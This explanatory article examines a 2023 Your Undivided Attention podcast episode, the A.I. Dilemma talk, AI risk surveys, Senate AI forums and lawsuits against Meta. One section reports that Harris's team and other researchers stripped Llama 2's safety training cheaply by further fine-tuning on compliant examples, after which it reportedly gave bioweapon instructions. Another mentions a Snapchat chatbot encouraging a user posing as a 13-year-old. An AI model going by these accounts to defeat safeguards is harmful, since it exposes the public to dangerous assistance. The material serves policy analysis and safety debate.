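# The 2023 "Ask Us Anything" episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention

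## The A.I. Dilemma: the argument behind the episode

*Your Undivided Attention* is a podcast about how new technologies affect people. Its hosts, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), the US nonprofit that produces it. Harris used to be a design ethicist at Google, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), and many people know him from the social media documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Raskin also co-founded the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication. On November 30, 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two answered listeners' questions, largely about AI, in an "Ask Us Anything" episode. Their answers built on the case they had made that spring in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk of about an hour.

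On the podcast Making Sense (2026), Harris recalled going to a conference around 2015 held by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Their interest in runaway AI frustrated him because he thought social media was already a runaway AI. In January 2023, by his account, friends who had moved to AI labs called to tell him that a large jump in capabilities was coming, that governments were not ready, and that the race between the companies was out of control. They wanted help raising awareness. He and Raskin interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and took the resulting presentation to New York, Washington and San Francisco.

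Harris did not name the callers, and the figure of 100 is a recollection from three years later. In the talk itself, the two spoke of "dozens" of phone calls. But CHT gave much the same account when it released the podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), on March 24 of that year. The recording most people have seen dates from March 9, 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The audience was a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco, according to the notes to the video, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

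### The argument of the talk

Harris and Raskin began from the idea that society has already met AI once and been harmed by it. They called this meeting *first contact*, and the AI involved was the kind that selects content, such as the ranking systems behind social media feeds. These systems have a fairly simple task, which is to predict which post or video will keep a person scrolling. Engineers told them to maximise engagement, and the speakers said nobody intended the addiction, polarisation and shortened attention spans that followed. By the time people noticed, children's friendships, journalism and election campaigns had come to depend on social media, which made the change very hard to undo. The speakers called this entanglement. *Second contact* is the meeting with AI that creates content, such as chatbots and image generators, and in March 2023 they believed there was still time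 to act before it became entangled too. They asserted the harms of first contact more than they proved them, so a listener who doubts that feeds caused polarisation will find the analogy weaker.

The argument that language models are a bigger problem than social media feeds rests largely on a technical change. Computer vision, speech recognition and image generation used to be separate fields. The transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, let researchers treat almost any data as a kind of language, including text, patches of an image, slices of sound, brain scans and DNA. The model learns by predicting the missing piece. Researchers in these fields once made small, separate gains, but because they now share a design, an advance in one field carries over to the others.

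The speakers added that larger models acquire abilities nobody planned. In one of their examples, a model cannot do arithmetic until it passes a certain size. In another, a model trained to answer questions only in English starts answering them in Persian. Models had also begun to produce text for their own further training, which the speakers took as a sign that progress would speed up. They nicknamed these systems Golems, after the clay figure of Jewish folklore, but said they did not mean that the models had minds or goals of their own.

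The argument rests on three rules. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities, which are often not obvious at the start. Nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could store everything, and the American jurist Louis Brandeis had to work out a right to privacy once mass-produced cameras were on the market. The second rule is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that without coordination the race ends in tragedy, because no participant can stop it alone. Social media companies raced for attention, and the speakers expected chatbots to start a race for intimacy, which would be won by whichever product became a person's closest confidant.

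They pointed mostly to haste as evidence that such a race was under way. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Snapchat had put a chatbot at the top of the chat lists of its users, many of whom were teenagers. When one of the speakers posed as a 13-year-old describing a trip with a much older man, the chatbot responded with encouragement.

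### The race between two firms

The second and third rules describe what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two firms might each have a new model and have to choose between testing it longer and releasing it now. The numbers in this example are invented, and higher ones are better for the firm.

| | Firm B tests longer | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
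| Firm A releases now | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by releasing. Releasing earns A one point more in either case, so A releases whatever it expects B to do. B faces the same payoffs and also releases. Each gets 2, though both would have got 3 by testing, and this happens even if neither is greedy or careless. Promises to test do not solve the problem, because each firm would gain by breaking its own.

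Fines or lawsuits can change the payoffs enough to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. If they add an expected cost of 1.5 to early release, the 4 becomes 2.5 and the 2 becomes 0.5. Any expected cost above 1 is enough.

A sceptic could object that if a botched release drives customers away, the firm in the example that releases alone may end up with less than 3. Each firm would then do best to test if its rival does, and a credible assurance between them might be enough to get both to test. Harris and Raskin did not measure what companies gain by releasing early. Fast adoption and hurried products fit their account, but they also fit a market in which people liked the product.

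The speakers' requests were modest compared with their warnings. They wanted companies to slow the public deployment of large language models, but said that research could continue. Makers, they argued, should have to show that a system is safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. The speakers also passed on other people's proposals to check who gets access to a powerful model and to hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Slowing deployment leaves a gap, because a firm that delays its release can keep racing in the laboratory, and the speakers' worry about abilities that nobody planned also applies to unreleased models.

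By May 11, 2023, the talk had 1.6 million views on YouTube, and the hosts devoted an episode, Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), to five objections. China is the most serious objection to the two-firm picture, since an agreement among American companies leaves a third player free to release models. The hosts replied that the contest should be over who can safely absorb AI into their society, and that Western haste was helping China to catch up. In the talk, they had given the example of a model that Facebook released to researchers, which leaked within days onto the open internet, where anyone could build on it. The leak is a good argument against careless release of model weights, but a weaker one for slowing a chatbot that stays on its maker's servers. They had also said that the Chinese government considered such models too hard to control to offer to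 its own public. That stopped being true within months, when Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to Chinese users in August 2023.

Another objection was that companies can only make AI safe by releasing it to the public quickly. The hosts accepted testing a system with real people, but not building an immature one into basic infrastructure, where the economy soon comes to depend on it. Others expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, and the hosts answered that a dysfunctional society would not realise many of the benefits. They also rejected the view that AI is "just a tool", arguing that GPT-4, given a goal, could make a plan and carry it out in a loop.

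The remaining objection was that the danger comes from bad actors. The hosts thought ordinary use was the larger risk, because AI would speed up everyday processes that already do damage. This follows from their account of social media, in which the harm came from a product working as designed.

### The survey figure

Near the start of the talk, the speakers said that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. They then asked who would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for which the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2021. It received 738 responses (17%), and each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions.

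The claim is based on a survey question about how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half of the respondents did say 10% or more. But the speakers left out disempowerment, which would also be terrible but which humanity could survive.

The writer Mathias Sundin criticized the figure, naming Harris, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023). He pointed out that only 162 people, 4% of those contacted, had answered that question. He also objected that Harris and others had picked the higher result, when a similar question about AI advances in general had a median of 5%. On a third question, which also covered good outcomes, the average respondent gave a 24% chance to an extremely good future and 14% to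 an extremely bad one.

His complaint about the 4% is mostly mistaken, because the response rate that matters is the 17%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explained that only small groups answered particular questions because the software had randomly chosen who saw them. In the 2023 round, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The 162 are therefore a random sample of the respondents, and the "half" has a sampling margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

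The complaint about selection is stronger. The control question received a higher estimate than the general question, though it should have received a lower one because it describes only one route to catastrophe. AI Impacts attributed this to chance or to a known bias, in which people find a specific story more probable than a general one. Either way, the second digit of these estimates means little. The 2023 round had more respondents and produced the same medians.

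| Question | 2022: answers, median | 2023: answers, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 149, 5% | 1,321, 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 162, 10% | 661, 10% |
| Long-run effect of human-level AI is extremely bad, e.g. extinction | 559, 5% | 2,704, 5% |

On the broadest question, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% between the two rounds. Selection bias remains a fair concern. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take part and told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys may attract junior people and those keen to be heard. However, Grace found the same 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before.

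The plane comparison is harder to defend. Sundin objected that the survey asked about a future superintelligence and that no such "airplane" existed, even as a blueprint. The speakers had in effect conceded this by telling their audience that they were not there to discuss an AI that outgrows human control. The survey figure concerns that scenario. The rest of the talk is about companies racing to release the chatbots of 2023, and its argument about that race does not depend on the figure.

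Sundin's confidence that such systems were remote also looks dated. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median estimate was 2% if progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. These probabilities are high, but the threshold of 10% of humanity is well short of extinction.

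Researchers' opinions on the speed of AI progress have probably shifted more than their opinions on extinction risk. In 2023, about 35% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

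### Chemistry, voices and the "last human election"

Harris and Raskin also claimed that language models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry, and that ChatGPT had therefore given 100 million people the means to make nerve gas from hardware-store supplies. The video notes list a paper for this claim, *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* In it, chemists took GPT-3, an older relative of the model in ChatGPT, and trained it further on small sets of chemical questions with their correct answers. It then predicted properties of molecules and materials about as well as specialised programs, and sometimes better when examples were scarce. This supports the speakers' remark that a general model could beat dedicated ones, but not their claim that the models taught themselves, because chemists supplied the training examples. Predicting a compound's properties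 is also very different from telling a novice how to make a poison.

The speakers said that 2023 would be the year in which "all content-based verification breaks", because software could now copy a voice from three seconds of audio. Losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by the Forecasting Research Institute, and many of the institute's forecasters expected deepfakes and personalised messages to push losses higher. These totals cover every kind of online crime, with or without AI, and a doubling over three years is a slower and more partial failure than the speakers described.

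The speakers also said that 2024 would be "the last human election". They meant that humans would remain as figureheads, but whoever had more computing power would win, because AI would write and test messages across the whole population while bots built relationships with voters over about six years. It is hard to say what would disprove this prediction, because the speakers allowed that something similar had arguably begun with the 2012 and 2016 campaigns, and the next presidential election is not until 2028.

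The 2026 midterm campaign gives the prediction little support. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that AI data centers had become a prominent issue in major races. In their poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. These results count against the idea that computing power now decides what voters think, although a national poll could easily miss the influence of bots in a single close race.

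## The episode of November 30, 2023: questions and answers

By the time Harris and Raskin answered listeners' questions in November 2023, the American government had begun to act on both social media and AI. In September the Senate invited Harris and Raskin to a closed meeting with the heads of the largest technology companies. On October 24 a large group of attorneys general sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and on October 30 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The episode notes, Center for Humane Technology's *2023 Ask Us Anything* (2023), refer listeners to all three.

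This was the podcast's second question-and-answer episode. The first, Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything*, was released on December 29, 2022, after a call for questions drew more than 100 responses from around the world. The second ran for 35 minutes, and its notes mention the rapid spread of AI, faster progress in neurotechnology (devices that read or stimulate the nervous system) and the continued ethical failures of social media.

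The notes include no transcript, and the only parts of the answers they record are two mistakes by Harris. He said that 41 attorneys general had sued Meta, when the number was 42, and he called Casey Mock, CHT's chief policy and public affairs officer, a "manager". The recommended listening is weak evidence of what else came up. It includes *The AI Dilemma*, conversations with Audrey Tang and Divya Siddarth about using technology to improve democracy, and one with Dan Vallone about how badly political opponents misjudge each other. The hosts gave their views on regulation and incentives in other interviews and episodes that year, though those statements were not answers to this episode's questions.

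### What the executive order required

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, who owned the models' weights (their trained parameters), and how the companies protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

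Under the order's provisional threshold, a model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs are considerably slower.

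This fell well short of the proof of safety before release that Harris and Raskin had asked for in the spring. Under the order, an AI company had to report its test results but could release the model regardless of the results. In the earlier two-firm example, a duty to report changes the payoffs little unless the reports lead to penalties or bad publicity.

Much of the rest of the order instructed federal agencies to write guidance, including standards for red-team tests and advice on labelling AI-generated content. Julia Stoyanovich, director of the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, attended a Senate meeting on AI two days after Biden signed the order. She had worried that the order would affect the discussion, but found that it did not, because it was mostly "still at a very high level" (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). The hosts discussed the order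 with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, in the November 2 episode, *A First Step Toward AI Regulation*.

### What the attorneys general alleged against Meta

The lawsuit concerned social media, the hosts' example of first contact. According to Platformer's *The states sue Meta over child safety*, the 233-page federal complaint accused Meta of a "scheme to exploit young users for profit". It alleged that Meta knowingly changed its products to keep children on them at the expense of their well-being, while misleading the public about its safety features and how much harmful content children saw. The product features at issue included endless feeds, "like" counts and frequent notifications.

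The attorneys general based their claims on two kinds of existing law, so they did not need a new one about algorithms. State consumer protection laws forbid unfair and deceptive business practices, and the attorneys general pointed to differences between what Meta told the public and what it allegedly knew. A federal children's privacy law requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, and the complaint alleged that Meta had collected such data without it.

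Counts of the plaintiffs varied because they did not all sue together. *33 state attorneys general sue Meta for harming kids* (Schwartz and Sternlicht, 2023) gives the number who joined the main federal complaint. Others filed separately, and WBUR's *Breaking down Massachusetts’ lawsuit against Meta* (2023) refers to Massachusetts and "over 40 other states". In all, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued. That makes 42 attorneys general, since the District has its own, so Harris may have remembered the number of states.

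The case fits the hosts' argument about incentives, because a large enough penalty could make addictive design unprofitable. It also shows how slowly liability can work. The attorneys general had been investigating for nearly two years, according to Platformer, and they began largely because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked internal documents. Instagram was 13 years old when they sued. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot next month might reasonably give little weight to a lawsuit that could come a decade later and may depend on someone leaking the evidence.

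### The workshop and the Senate forum

Two episodes in September described the hosts' own efforts to influence AI companies and Congress. The first, Center for Humane Technology's *Spotlight on AI* (2023), came out on September 11 and covered a workshop that CHT ran in Silicon Valley for leading AI researchers. The hosts gave their impressions of where the researchers thought AI was heading and whether the researchers had a plan if things went wrong. CHT's notes don't list participants or conclusions, so the workshop is poor evidence of what researchers in general believed.

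Two days later, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which he meant to prepare for legislation. Miller counted 22 invited participants and more than 65 senators. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended. The press had to stay outside and senators could not ask questions, which Senator Elizabeth Warren called a "terrible precedent".

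Schumer asked the participants whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands. Harris thought this was an important step. In an interview at the forum for Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he called the competition between the companies a "race to release". He rejected the argument that AI's future is too uncertain to regulate, because he believed the race already showed where things were going. The race is a good reason to expect hurried products, but it is much weaker evidence of which harms will follow or how bad they will be. Harris went far beyond this evidence when he answered "Yes" when asked whether AI threatened humanity.

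He was less definite about the remedy. He said the problem was "not going to be as simple as passing a law", and the participants had not discussed particular agencies. He noted with approval that Musk, a critic of regulators, had said he was glad that the agencies overseeing aviation and drugs exist. On Politico's podcast *How to confront the 'AI dilemma'*, he and Raskin argued that Washington would have to move faster to keep AI's risks in check.

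In June, Harris had told NPR (2023) that ordinary people should call their members of Congress and ask for international regulation and guardrails. That autumn, callers would have had no comprehensive bill to support. Schumer's remarks after the forum suggested that a legislative framework was at least months away, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Callers could have supported narrower proposals, such as a bill two senators introduced in October to require labels on AI-generated content.

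The hosts described the forum in the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), released on September 18. The center later corrected Harris's claim there that GPT-3 could not find vulnerabilities in computer code. GPT-3 could find them, though GPT-4 was far better at it. The correction matters for the hosts' broader argument because testing a smaller model gives no warning of an ability that appears suddenly in a larger one, but if the smaller model already has a weak version of the ability, developers can measure it and may see the danger coming.

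### The dispute over open-weight models

The sharpest exchange at the forum was about Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023 for anyone to download. Harris said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing its safety controls, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet, according to two people who described the closed meeting anonymously to The Washington Post.

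The evidence for the first part of Harris's claim is much better than for the second. Llama 2 had learned to refuse dangerous requests during fine-tuning, a final round of training that adjusts the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can continue the training with examples in which the model complies. In October, a group of researchers including Jeffrey Ladish reported undoing the safety training of a mid-sized Llama 2 model for less than $200 without damaging its general abilities. Ladish was a guest on the podcast the following month.

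It is unclear whether the instructions would have worked. A model can produce a confidently worded recipe that is wrong, and a correct one adds little danger if the same steps are easy to find elsewhere. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had told a Senate subcommittee that existing AI tools could supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making biological weapons, but only incompletely and unreliably. He expected this could change within two or three years. Llama 2 was weaker than the best models available then, so Zuckerberg was probably right that it added little danger. Harris's demonstration was still a fair warning about releasing stronger models in the same way, since their safeguards would be just as easy to remove.

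Zuckerberg made a broader case for openness in his prepared text, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). He argued that American companies should set the technical standard the world uses, particularly because the next leading open model was coming from Abu Dhabi. He also said that Meta could build in safeguards, that open software is generally safer because more people can find and fix its faults, and that free access helps smaller businesses and individuals compete.

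The comparison with open software only partly works. When programmers find a fault in ordinary open software, they can usually locate the faulty lines, and users have a reason to install the corrected version. Researchers also benefit from being able to study an open model, but its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like lines of code, and a person who wants the dangerous version can keep the old file. Zuckerberg also mentioned filters added by cloud providers, which he said would protect the systems "most people will actually use", but that leaves out the few people Harris was worried about.

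The argument about access is harder to answer. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with them and at what price. In a statement after the forum, Harris complained that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'" A company that keeps its model closed also makes decisions for many people, although it can reverse them.

The two sides were closer than their exchange suggests. Zuckerberg said that Meta did not open everything and would reconsider if its systems came close to superintelligence, and Altman told reporters that open release was fine for some systems but perhaps not for future ones. Elizabeth Seger, who appeared on the podcast with Ladish on November 21, had argued in a paper that September that some highly capable models may be too risky to release openly, and that developers could get many of the benefits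 in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. The disagreement was largely about which systems were too risky to release openly and who should decide. The executive order postponed that decision by asking the Commerce Department to consult on open-weight models and report back.

### China and the large companies

A common objection was that any American regulation of AI would let China take the lead. Harris and Raskin had replied in the spring that Western haste was helping China to catch up, and on August 31 they discussed the subject in a full episode with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, and the journalist Karen Hao. In June, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones and depended heavily on research from abroad, so the United States could regulate without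 losing its lead.

China was also regulating its own companies. In July 2023 it issued rules requiring generative AI to conform to socialist ideology, as the Press Herald noted. These rules are evidence against the idea that Chinese companies were free to release whatever they liked while American ones waited for permission. However, they were mainly about political control and do not show that China would have joined a safety agreement.

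The objection was still very influential in Washington. At the last forum, on national security, held on December 6, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, by Miller's count. Most of the technology companies present argued for more government spending to speed up development. Fear of a rival can help win support for controls on exports such as model weights, but it makes it much harder to win support for a general slowdown.

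Others worried that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition. A licence or a long safety test takes up a much larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's, and established companies can help to write the rules. According to Miller, about 60% of the participants at the first forum were well-known figures from big technology companies.

The unanimous show of hands could support either side, because companies caught in a race have good reason to want a rule that also binds their competitors, and a company hoping to keep newcomers out would raise its hand too. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer presented the vote as consensus, but it committed the companies only to some role for government, and they could still fight over every detail.

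At the forum on catastrophic risks, also on December 6, participants quickly dismissed the theory that companies were exaggerating the danger to shut out rivals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that financial interest seemed to work the other way, since almost everyone who put the chance of catastrophe at zero worked for AI companies or invested in them. This is one participant's impression of a small meeting, and a company can profit from playing down a risk at one time and from strict rules at another.

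A better answer is to write rules that burden small companies less. In his statement to the Senate, Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation wanted regulation that would stop a few dominant companies from shaping the market for their own benefit, but he did not think small businesses or open-source developers should be exempt. The executive order's reporting threshold helped limit the burden on small companies, because only a very well-funded company could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, though, a fixed threshold applies to smaller companies too.

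### Present harms and future ones

Some critics thought talk of catastrophe was distracting Congress from damage AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told senators at the first forum that they should pay more attention to systems that fail in ordinary use, particularly when the errors affect people who are poorly represented in the training data. GPT-4 had done well on the entrance exam for American medical schools, but Raji pointed out that this did not make it fit to give medical advice. Someone would have to test it in a clinical setting, where IBM's Watson had earlier failed.

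The evidence for such harms was stronger than for most of the future ones. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Harris and Raskin invited Buolamwini onto the podcast on October 26, so they were not ignoring this work. At a later forum, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Miller that some products had an even more basic problem. They did not appear to work for anyone, and he gave the example of software that judges job applicants from video.

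Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation made a different objection. Summarizing her remarks to the December forum in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she noted that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grand and uncertain claims. She compared the risk with the fear that a particle accelerator might create a black hole. Physicists could answer that fear with calculations and evidence from cosmic rays, which have produced similar collisions for billions of years. AI researchers had nothing comparable, and Russell complained that nobody at the forum who dismissed the danger claimed to know how to control a system more capable than people. Still, the lack of a proof of safety does not establish how likely the danger is, or how much money and attention senators should take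 from other problems to address it.

The hosts' position was easier to reconcile with Raji's than with Omaar's. They had said in the spring that ordinary use of AI was a larger risk than bad actors, and Harris's example at the forum was voice cloning, which criminals could already use. Both Harris and Raji wanted companies to test their systems before people came to rely on them, but they would have tested for different things. A careful clinical trial can show that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to some patients, which a red team checking whether the model helps with biological weapons would miss, but the trial will not reveal what the same model can do once someone removes its safeguards.

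## What became of the laws and lawsuits the episode pointed to

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a notice to Congress. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Revoking it ended the duty to report training plans and red-team results. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

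Much of what survived was advice that agencies had already published, such as a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. The order had postponed the question of whether to restrict open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring for signs of danger. The Trump administration kept the department's AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their makers, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

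States then passed their own laws. A California law signed in September 2025 uses the same computing threshold as Biden's order and requires developers of models above it to report serious safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Neither law requires proof of safety before release, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies that spend billions on computing.

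The federal government's main response was to try to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, but in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court.

### The verdicts against Meta and Google

The California and New York laws do not give an injured person a right to damages, so people seeking damages have to sue on other grounds. In March 2026, two juries found against Meta in cases separate from the attorneys general's multistate suit. One of the juries also found against Google, which owns YouTube.

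The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her main legal obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform* (Huamani, 2026) reported that her lawyers focused instead on design features such as autoplay.

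It was a negligence case, so the jury had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether this had harmed her. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors answered yes to all seven questions. They found that the company was negligent in designing or operating the platform, and that it failed to warn of a danger to minors that it knew or should have known about. They also found that each failure was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, which matters because depression usually has several causes.

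The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta was to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In June the judge refused a new trial and rejected the Section 230 defence, as Insurance Journal reported in *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta and Google filed notices of appeal in July.

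Six million dollars is trivial for Meta and Google, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. Meta settled the next Los Angeles test case during jury selection in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, days after the episode. The state alleged that Meta had lied about how safe its platforms were for children, and that its design choices had exposed them to sexual exploitation. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, and the $375 million award was the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled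 that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the damage. He also ordered five years of supervised changes, including time limits for minors.

However, he refused to order Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay. According to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he said such an order might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, and would "risk competitively damaging Meta's platforms to an unreasonable extent" because the whole industry uses these features. He thought legislators or regulators should be the ones to change them. This is close to Harris and Raskin's argument that no company can leave a race on its own.

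Meta appealed the jury verdict and said it would appeal the nuisance ruling too. The attorney general told Source NM he expected this to take "months, if not years".

In a separate New Mexico case against Meta, about privacy, a jury found that the company had wilfully made 26 false statements about data privacy, hate speech and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. On October 21, 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). That is nearly $12,000 for each resident of the state, so the amount is an obvious thing to challenge on appeal. Meta expects to win an appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

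### The multistate settlement

The suit the podcast's notes pointed to took almost three years to reach trial. Meta tried to have it dismissed in 2024, asked for judgment without a trial in 2026, and then appealed under Section 230. All three attempts failed, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026).

The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first, out of 29 states then in the case, and the jury only advised the judge (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). Meta had disclosed that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, nearly its entire market value (Ortutay, 2026, *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet*). Legal experts thought such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible.

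Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join. Mealey's reported in *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) that the judge approved the deal the same day.

Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide "like" counts from them, offer them a non-personalised feed, and give an independent auditor broad access to information. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This clause reduces Meta's competitive disadvantage from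 acting first, because the strictest limits apply only once its rivals have accepted limits too.

The money alone may not change much. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) put Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so an average payment of $1.7 billion a year is less than 1% of it. The product changes probably matter more, since they reduce the time Meta can sell to advertisers. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether Meta had broken the law.

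According to the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin testified against the companies, and he and Harris discussed the March verdicts in an episode about whether this was social media's "Big Tobacco moment".

### Mock's liability framework

CHT wanted similar pressure on AI companies before the harm was widespread. In a 2024 episode, its policy chief, Casey Mock, proposed using product liability, the law under which people sue the maker of a defective car or drug. CHT had written a framework of principles for legislators, which its *Policy in Action* presents as a way to change incentives in a race that encourages reckless design. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for similar laws, quotes the framework's aim as encouraging "the responsible development and use of the riskiest AI systems".

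To win a product liability case, a plaintiff usually has to show that the product was defective, for example because a safer design was practical or the maker failed to warn of a danger. For a chatbot, the question could be whether the company could have made it end a conversation about suicide without making the chatbot worse for other users. Software companies have often argued that they provide a service, or speech, so product law does not apply to them. Using product liability for AI therefore depends on persuading legislators or judges that an AI system is a product. Its advantage over a detailed safety code is that nobody has to predict each new kind of harm.

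Suppose that in the two-firm example, releasing early now brings expected damages of 2, for example from a one-in-ten chance of having to pay 20. The payoffs for testing stay the same.

| | Firm B tests longer | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests longer | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| Firm A releases now | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Testing now earns each firm one point more whatever its rival does, so both test, and neither has to trust the other.

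The result depends on the firms expecting to pay damages. If harm is so hard to prove that only a quarter of claims succeed, the expected cost falls from 2 to 0.5 and releasing early becomes profitable again. At a discount rate of 10% a year, damages of 2 paid in ten years are worth about 0.8 today, which is also too little to deter early release.

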